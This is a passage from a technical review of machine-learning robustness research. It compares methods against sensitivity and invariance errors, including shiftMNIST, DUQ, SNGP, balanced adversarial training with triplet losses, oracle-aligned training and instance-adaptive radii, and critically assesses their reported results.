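They then built *shiftMNIST*, which adds an easy clue to every training digit. In one version, the position of a single pixel on the left border reveals the class, and the test pictures lack this pixel. In the other, each class has its own type of background texture, and the test pictures pair digits and textures at random. All the networks had errors of about 0.5% or less while the clue was reliable. The table gives their errors when the clue was missing or random.

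| Test pictures | ResNet, cross-entropy | Invertible network, cross-entropy | Invertible network, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel code removed | 73.8% | 57.1% | 34.7% |
| Textures randomised | 87.8% | 73.7% | 60.0% |

When only the loss changed, the invertible network's error fell by 22 percentage points on the pixel code and 14 on the textures. The paper highlights a larger improvement, of up to 38 points, which compares the invertible network trained with the new loss to the ResNet, a different kind of network. Even with the new loss, the errors are very high for digits that people can easily read.

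Removing the pixel does not change the true label, so a classifier that changes its answer makes a sensitivity error relative to the training picture. The texture test comes closer to measuring invariance errors. Suppose a 3 appears on the background normally used for 5s. If the network answers "5", it gives the same answer it would give to a real 5 on that background, although the digit is different. A classifier that used only the texture would be wrong about 90% of the time, and the ResNet's error rate was close to that. However, the paper doesn't report how many of the wrong answers matched the texture.

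### Generative classifiers as a larger-scale alternative

Jacobsen and colleagues tested the new loss only on versions of MNIST. Larger images are harder, because an invertible network can't shrink its internal representation and so needs a lot of memory. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) tried invertible networks for a related purpose and could not get both good accuracy and good uncertainty estimates on realistic data. The contest between the two classifiers is another weakness, because the network may learn to make the label unreadable only to the classifier it is trained against, and a stronger one could still recover it.

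Li and colleagues avoid both problems by training a generative model of each class, which estimates how likely the whole picture is if it belongs to that class. The classifier picks the class whose model gives the picture the highest likelihood. A model that learned only the background would assign a low likelihood to the bird in front of it, so training continues to reward learning the rest of the picture.

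They trained image classifiers from diffusion models and measured accuracy on groups of pictures where the usual shortcut fails. On Waterbirds, where the background usually indicates the type of bird, accuracy in the worst group was 79.4%, compared with 32.2% for an ordinary classifier. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and very few of the blond people are men, worst-group accuracy was 69.4%, compared with 50.5% for an ordinary classifier, but balancing the classes in the training data already gave 68.9%. On online comments, the generative classifier's accuracy was eight points higher in the worst group but almost eleven points lower overall.

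These classifiers have to evaluate every class separately, and the diffusion models need many passes for each class. Li and colleagues say this currently takes too much computation to be practical. They also found in simulations that the advantage disappears when the feature that truly determines the class is noisy.

Modelling the whole picture probably does not prevent invariance errors either. Tramèr and colleagues tested ABS, a generative digit classifier, on digits whose true label had changed, and it agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

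### Keeping different inputs apart

Other methods are designed to preserve the differences between inputs, whether or not those differences matter for the class. Researchers usually use them to recognise inputs from outside the training data by checking how far their features lie from those of training inputs. The check fails if the network gives an outside input the same features as a training picture, which van Amersfoort and colleagues named **feature collapse**. The two inputs then lie in the same pre-image at an internal layer, even though they are very different.

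Their method, called DUQ, learns a centre for each class in feature space. For each class c, it computes a score K_c that is 1 when an input's features lie exactly at the centre and falls towards 0 with distance. To prevent collapse, it adds a two-sided gradient penalty to the loss:

λ × ( ‖∇ₓ Σ K_c‖² − 1 )²

The sum is over the scores for all classes, ∇ₓ is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the gradient has length 1. If the total score doesn't change with the pixels, the gradient is zero and the penalty is λ. A one-sided penalty, which applies only to gradients longer than 1, would be zero for a network that gives every input the same features. In a test on points in a plane, a network trained with the one-sided penalty gave high certainty to regions far from any training data, while one trained with the two-sided penalty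 did not.

With the penalty, DUQ trained on CIFAR-10 was more certain about a random CIFAR-10 picture than about a random photograph of a house number 92.7% of the time, compared with 86.1% without it. Van Amersfoort and colleagues say their explanation for this improvement is speculative. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.2% to 93.2% with the penalty. The total score is a single number, so its gradient points in only one of the 3,072 directions in which a CIFAR-10 picture can change. The penalty does not affect the other directions, and the network can still ignore changes along them.

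*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) presents SNGP, a method that limits how much a network can shrink or stretch a change to its input in any direction. It applies to residual networks, whose layers compute x + g(x), where g is the learned part. If g changes by at most α times as much as its input, with α below 1, it can never fully cancel a change in x, so each layer multiplies the distance between two inputs by at least 1 − α and at most 1 + α. To keep α small, SNGP uses *spectral normalisation*, which scales down a layer's weights whenever they could stretch some input by more than a chosen limit.

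The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With α = 0.5, ten layers could shrink a distance to a thousandth or stretch it 58-fold. SNGP also replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain far from its training data. Accuracy hardly changed, but a standard detection score (out of 1) for telling CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers rose from 0.781 for an ordinary network to 0.974 with spectral normalisation alone, 0.976 with the new output layer alone and 0.990 with both.

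### The guarantee fails when networks shrink pictures

Smith, Huang and colleagues found in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) that the guarantee does not apply to the networks in use. They proved that no function that reduces the number of dimensions can keep all distances above a fixed fraction of their original size. A typical network of this kind reduces a CIFAR-10 picture from 3,072 values to 640 features, so any picture can be changed slightly in at least 2,432 independent directions with almost no effect on the features. The guarantee also requires a spectral normalisation limit below 1, but researchers had usually set it between 3 and 6.

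Smith and colleagues offer another explanation for the good results. Under certain conditions, these networks roughly preserve coarse differences, such as large light and dark areas, while shrinking the picture destroys fine ones. The property behind this explanation almost always held in their tests on natural pictures. But they also constructed pictures that were far from an original and had nearly the same features, by repeatedly stepping in directions that left the features unchanged. Filters inside the network prevented this for coarse differences but greatly reduced accuracy.

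Other comparisons also leave the link between the constraint and the results in doubt. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reports that spectral normalisation raised one method's detection score from 0.498, no better than chance, to 0.959, but the two versions also used different network designs. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) found that for some of these methods, the strength of the constraint was only weakly related to performance. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks* (2024) builds limits in both directions into the network, but its test of uncertainty on points in a plane is weak evidence of how the method would perform on photographs.

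Ordinary accuracy can't reveal feature collapse. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) describes two small networks that both reached about 99% accuracy, even though one of them gave the two classes strongly correlated features.

### Does preserving distance preserve the class?

Liu and colleagues write that the lower limit prevents a network from being "unnecessarily invariant to the semantically meaningful changes". They expect the lower and upper limits together to make distances between features reflect meaning and not just pixels. But a limit is only as meaningful as the distance it uses, which for spectral normalisation is L2. An imperceptible change in brightness and a repainted patch that erases a distant bird can have the same L2 size, so the lower limit guarantees both the same minimum effect on the features.

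Keeping all the features distinct would not ensure that the classifier uses them either. In the example with a and b, a network could pass both to its last layer unchanged, and that layer could still use only a. An output layer that measures distance would help, because an input with a = 1 and b = 0 is unlike anything in the training data. The classifier would still give the wrong answer, but with less confidence, and a person could check it.

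This warning might not appear on real digits. An edit that turns twenty black pixels white has an L2 size of about 4.5, while some unaltered MNIST images of the same digit are 16 apart. A digit edited into another class may therefore look no more unusual than ordinary handwriting. The main experiments on DUQ and SNGP use images from other datasets, such as house numbers, and don't test edits of this kind.

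Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, compared features from networks they trained on narrow collections, such as satellite or tissue images, with features from DINOv2, a network that other researchers had trained on a wide variety of pictures. With each set of features, they tried to detect both unseen classes from the same collection and completely different kinds of picture. The comparison shows how keeping pictures apart differs from recognising their class. The table gives the share of familiar pictures wrongly rejected at a threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones, averaged over ten collections.

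| Features | Unseen classes, same collection | Different kinds of picture |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the collection | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| DINOv2 | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| DINOv2 first, then the trained network | 64.3% | 2.5% |

DINOv2's features separated satellite images from handwritten digits almost perfectly, but they separated types of land less well than the trained network's features did. Combining the two kept most of the advantages of both. Yang and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, training on a single kind of picture discards whatever all the training pictures have in common, because what they share doesn't help tell the classes apart. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) also finds that such networks suffer a severe loss of feature dimensions, and uses a second network as a teacher to counteract it.

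To rule out invariance errors in the features, a requirement has to refer to meaning. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) requires that inputs with different meanings have different features. Tramèr and colleagues' lemma implies that measuring differences in meaning perfectly would be as hard as building a perfect classifier. The 2024 paper also suggests a more practical check: withholding some of the training data and seeing whether the trained network gives the withheld examples distinct features. This check can reveal collapse only for the differences that someone has thought to test.

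## Training against both kinds of error at once

A more direct approach is to train the network on examples of both errors. Simply adding invariance adversarial examples, with their new labels, to ordinary adversarial training can produce contradictory labels. Suppose the L-infinity ball of radius 0.3 around a handwritten 3 contains a faintly drawn 5. Training on the invariance example teaches the network to label this picture "5", which gives it a high loss for the label "3". PGD searches the ball for pictures with a high loss for "3", so it may find this one or a close neighbour, which adversarial training then labels "3" again. This becomes more likely as the network gets better at labelling the picture "5".

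Edits that change some pixel by more than twice the radius don't cause this conflict, because the balls around the two digits don't overlap. The twenty-pixel edit that turns a 3 into a 5 is one example.

### Adding label-changed digits to the training set

Rauter and colleagues tried to train MNIST classifiers against both kinds of error, using 500 digits that the algorithm of Tramèr and colleagues had altered and people had then labelled. They either retrained an already trained network on these digits or included all 500 in every round of adversarial training, alongside 1,000 new PGD examples.

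| Training | Unaltered digits | PGD attack at 0.3 | Digits edited by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| PGD | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Ordinary, then altered digits | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| PGD, then altered digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| PGD and altered digits together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

The last column shows agreement with human labels on the digits that Tramèr and colleagues edited by hand. The training digits came from an algorithm, so the network could not do well on the hand-edited ones just by recognising that algorithm's style.

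Retraining the PGD network in a second stage removed much of its resistance to ordinary attacks. Joint training worked better, but the ordinary network's answers still matched people's labels most often on the edited digits. Extra training on altered digits didn't help that network, perhaps because 500 pictures are too few to generalize from.

Whether joint training is worthwhile depends on which attacks the network will face. If a share ψ of the attacks are invariance examples, Rauter and colleagues calculate the combined score as

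ψ × (score on edited digits) + (1 − ψ) × (score under PGD)

The jointly trained network has the highest combined score if ψ is between 0.43 and 0.90. With equal shares, it scores 75.0% and the PGD network scores 73.4%. Each score comes from 100 pictures, so this small difference could be due to chance.

The scores also fluctuated during training. After 923 rounds, the jointly trained network scored 87% under PGD and 76% on the edited digits, which would be almost all of the PGD network's robustness with far fewer invariance errors. But Rauter and colleagues picked this round after seeing the scores, so the same network might do less well on new pictures.

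The fall from 88.9% to 79.0% under PGD may partly reflect cases where the jointly trained network was right to change its answer. Tramèr and colleagues had estimated that a classifier that agrees with people could keep the original label on only about 80% of digits at this radius. Nobody relabelled the attacked digits to check.

### Pulling synonyms together and pushing antonyms apart

Label-changed inputs are easier to produce for text, because an algorithm can swap a word for its antonym. Chen and colleagues did this for the sentence pairs in MNLI and for Quora Question Pairs, where a model decides whether two questions are duplicates. Each edit meant to change the label replaced one word with an antonym from WordNet, a lexical database. They also made edits meant to keep the label, replacing any number of words with near-synonyms found by comparing word vectors.

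They attacked only pairs, such as duplicate questions, whose label would probably change if a word were replaced with its antonym, but they did not have people check the results. They acknowledge that this assumption sometimes fails. For example, if "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" becomes "the weather is bad, we should go out and have fun", the sentence still implies that "we should have some outdoor activities".

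Chen and colleagues first tested A2T and SAFER, two existing defences against synonym attacks. A2T is a form of adversarial training for text, and SAFER is a certified method that swaps random words for synonyms throughout training. The table also includes the team's own method, Balanced Adversarial Training (BAT). Each cell gives the success rate of synonym attacks, which cause sensitivity errors, and then that of antonym attacks, which cause invariance errors.

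| Training | BERT, MNLI | RoBERTa, MNLI | BERT, Quora | RoBERTa, Quora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37% / 57% | 31% / 56% | 21% / 45% | 19% / 41% |
| A2T | 22% / 57% | 20% / 57% | 15% / 36% | 13% / 42% |
| SAFER | 11% / 63% | 10% / 67% | 5% / 50% | 5% / 46% |
| BAT (triplet version) | 26% / 34% | 28% / 33% | 16% / 16% | 17% / 13% |

SAFER made antonym attacks more successful in all four cases, by 5 to 11 percentage points. A2T raised their success rate by one or two points for RoBERTa and lowered it for BERT, by nearly nine points on the Quora questions. The A2T figures therefore don't support Chen and colleagues' claim that both defences are more vulnerable to antonym attacks. The evidence for a trade-off is good for SAFER but weak for A2T. SAFER's effect also varied with the type of edit, because when Chen and colleagues added or removed "not" instead of swapping in antonyms, it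 increased errors on the Quora questions but not significantly on MNLI.

BAT trains on three versions of each text: the original x, a version x_s with synonyms and a version x_a with an antonym. If d is the distance between two texts' internal representations, the loss is

usual loss + λ × max(0, d(x, x_s) + m − d(x, x_a))

The second part is called a triplet loss. It is zero only if the antonym version is further from the original than the synonym version is, by at least the margin m. Suppose the synonym version is at distance 0.1 and the antonym version at 0.3. With m = 1, which worked best, the penalty is 0.1 + 1 − 0.3 = 0.8. Training can reduce it by pulling the synonym version closer or pushing the antonym version away. (A pairwise version of BAT has a separate penalty for each distance, and it reduced antonym errors slightly less.)

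This loss doesn't need the antonym version's new label. That is convenient for MNLI, where a pair that is no longer an entailment could be either a contradiction or neutral. A different representation doesn't guarantee a different answer, but in practice the answers changed more often. BAT reduced both kinds of error compared with ordinary training, with almost no effect on accuracy. However, synonym attacks succeeded at least twice as often against BAT as against SAFER.

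The test also closely resembled the training. The attack chose which words to replace more carefully than the random edits in training, but its antonyms came from the same source. A model could do well on the Quora questions by treating any antonym as a sign that two questions are not duplicates. Because some antonyms leave the label unchanged, the attack's ideal success rate isn't zero. A model that changed its answer after every antonym would get the outdoor activities example wrong.

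Ovalle, Czyzycki and Hsieh (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning*, also used triplet losses, but on MNIST and with the label-changed inputs in the opposite role. One loss pulls a digit towards a version altered by a single-step gradient attack and away from a real digit of another class. The other does the same with a version altered by Tramèr and colleagues' algorithm. The first loss is appropriate because the altered image still shows the same digit. But if the algorithm has turned a 3 into a 5, the second loss trains the network to represent that 5 like a 3.

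Ovalle and colleagues report that accuracy on the algorithm's digits rose from 85.67% to 87.80%, and call these results preliminary. They don't state which label they counted as correct. If it was the original label, the rise means the network made more invariance errors. Tramèr and colleagues' PGD networks agreed with people on at most 56% of digits whose labels had changed, so the high starting accuracy suggests that Ovalle and colleagues used the original label or that most of the edits had failed to change the digit. Their results are therefore not evidence that the method reduces invariance errors.

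### Using the network in place of the oracle

For photographs, no simple edit corresponds to an antonym. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, used the finding that attacks on robust networks often produce pictures that resemble another class. They wanted to train CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of 16/255, twice the usual radius. In their example, a picture of a frog attacked at this radius looks partly like a deer, but ordinary adversarial training still uses the label "frog". Doubling the training radius reduced a PGD-trained network's accuracy on unaltered pictures from 81.1% to 64.9%.

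Ideally, they write, a network should keep its answer when people would, change it to people's new answer when they would change theirs, and be free to give any answer when people can't tell what a picture shows. As people can't label pictures during training, *oracle-aligned adversarial training* uses the network itself as a substitute. It starts like ordinary adversarial training, with a gradually increasing radius. Once the radius passes 12/255, it alternates between two kinds of batch:

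- **Pictures meant to keep their label.** The attack increases the loss but incurs a penalty for moving the picture's internal features away from the original's. The network then learns to give these pictures the same prediction as the originals.
- **Pictures whose label may have changed.** An ordinary PGD attack makes a strongly altered picture, and the network trains on a weaker version of it. The target is α × (prediction on the original) + (1 − α) × (prediction on the strongly altered picture).

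Suppose the network gives "frog" a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.3 on the strongly altered picture, with the rest going to "deer". If α is 0.75, the target for "frog" is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. The network should still answer "frog", but with less confidence. With these predictions, the target for "deer" would be higher than the target for "frog" only if α were below one third.

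This reduces the training penalty on a network that responds to the deer. But it can't correct a network that doesn't respond to the deer, because that network would give "frog" a high probability on both pictures, and the target would be "frog" too. The method can therefore prevent new invariance errors but not remove existing ones.

On a large network, Addepalli and colleagues compared their method with AWP, a leading method that also perturbs the network's weights during training. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was about the same. Robust accuracy was 58.0%, against 56.2% for AWP, under AutoAttack at 8/255, and 35.3%, against 30.9%, at 16/255 under two attacks that don't use gradients and were not used in training. They chose these two attacks because the resulting pictures usually keep their true label. They inspected examples by eye but didn't have people label the test pictures. They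 also left out their second ideal goal, matching people's new answers, because labels were too hard to get.

Further tests on a smaller network suggest that the oracle-aligned parts contributed less to robustness than these gains imply. Without the feature penalty and the blended target, the network kept the original label on 32.0% of pictures under one of the gradient-free attacks at 16/255, compared with 31.2% for the full method and 28.5% for AWP. The improvement over AWP must therefore have come from other changes to the training. The oracle-aligned parts raised accuracy on unaltered pictures from 77.2% to 80.2%, as we would expect if they removed some contradictory training examples.

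Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training pushes a network's class boundary needlessly far away in some directions. Their remedy is helper-based adversarial training (HAT). According to *HALO* (2025), HAT takes an adversarial change δ to a picture x and adds a helper picture, x + 2δ, labelled with whatever a second, non-robust network predicts for x + δ.

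If the radius is 8/255 and the ordinary network classifies the attacked frog as a deer, the robust network is trained to classify the image as "frog" at 8/255 and the helper, at 16/255, as "deer". This limits how far the "frog" label extends. But the ordinary network may be responding to a pattern that people don't notice, so the helper may still look like a frog. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli call the helpers "wrongly labelled". HAT therefore limits invariance in the directions an attack would take, whether or not the true label changes there.

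### A different radius for each picture

The contradiction can also be avoided by keeping label-changed pictures out of the ball. In theory, radii that depend on the input can do this, but a training method has to estimate them. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, illustrate the need with a CIFAR-10 bird that has pictures of deer within 8/255. Their method starts with about ten passes through the data at a fixed radius, then adjusts each picture's radius on every pass:

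1. Attack the picture with PGD at slightly more than its current radius. If the network still gives the original label, increase the radius.
2. Otherwise, attack at the current radius. If the network gives the original label, keep the radius.
3. Otherwise, reduce the radius.

On CIFAR-10, this raised a small network's accuracy on unaltered pictures from 83.2% to 87.3%, while robust accuracy under PGD fell only from 42.4% to 41.2%. On ImageNet, accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 51.0% to 62.7%. Robust accuracy rose by about 11 points against attacks of size 4/255 but fell by 13 at 16/255. Some of that fall may have come from the larger attacks changing what the pictures showed, which the test doesn't check.

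The adjustment can worsen invariance errors because it measures the distance to the network's class boundary rather than the true one. A failed attack increases the radius, even if it failed because the network ignores a change that people would notice. For example, a robust MNIST network might label everything within 0.3 of a certain 3 as a "3", including a faint 5. PGD finds no change of answer, so the radius grows and the network trains to ignore even larger changes. Conversely, a network that reacts to a meaningless pattern gets a smaller radius, which removes protection where it is most needed.

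The two distances seem to be related. Balaji and colleagues show that many pictures with small radii are ambiguous and look like another class after a change of 16/255, while those with large radii clearly show one object. But they based this on selected pictures and did not measure invariance errors.

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, also rely on the network's own boundary, but they try to move it away from the data. For each correctly classified picture, their method estimates the smallest change that makes the network answer wrongly, by running PGD and then searching along the direction it found. It then trains on the changed picture with the original label, which pushes the boundary further out, and stops pushing once the distance reaches a chosen maximum. Training at a fixed radius beyond the current boundary, by contrast, may not move the boundary. In one comparison,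 37.8% of training pictures were within an L2 distance of 0.05 of the boundary after PGD training, compared with 20.4% after MMA training.

This is useful against sensitivity errors, but only the chosen maximum stops the boundary from moving past the point where the true label changes, and that maximum is the same for every picture. Ding and colleagues set it as high as 32/255 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unaltered pictures stayed at 84.4%, which they take as a sign that the method stops pursuing margins it cannot achieve. They tested it with PGD and with attacks transferred from other networks, and found 47.2% robust accuracy at 8/255. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists only 37.2% for an MMA network under AutoAttack.

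*Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) acknowledges that such methods depend on a good estimate of the true margin. It treats falling accuracy on unaltered validation images as a sign that the margin has been overestimated. This check can detect a boundary that has moved past real images of another class, but not a boundary that has moved past only edited digits, because the validation set contains none.

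Wang and colleagues questioned whether large radii around borderline pictures are useful. They trained a CIFAR-10 network and picked out the pictures that an attack of less than 0.8/255 could make it misclassify. Reducing the radius for these pictures from 8/255 to 0.8/255, or even to zero, hardly affected the network's final robustness, and a suitable radius improved its accuracy on unaltered pictures. Reducing the radius for the other pictures made the network much less robust. Forcing a constant answer around borderline pictures therefore seems to reduce accuracy without improving robustness.

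Wang and colleagues' full method uses a small fixed radius for borderline pictures and adds a loss that encourages the network's internal representation to change gradually as a picture changes. Compared with PGD training of a small network, it raised accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures from 82.9% to 83.7% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.7% to 47.9%. But the method still trains the network to keep its final answer constant under attack. It may make the internal representation less invariant, but they did not test whether the answer changes when the true label does.

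All these estimates come from the network, so they share its mistakes. A picture's contrast is a clue that doesn't depend on the network. In examples from Addepalli and colleagues, low-contrast pictures change class at smaller radii than high-contrast ones. This happens because an object brighter than its background by c disappears when an attacker darkens it by c/2 and brightens the background by c/2. At a radius of 16/255, an attacker can erase any object that differs from its background by less than about 0.13. Addepalli and colleagues used contrast only to group their test pictures, but it could also help set training radii.
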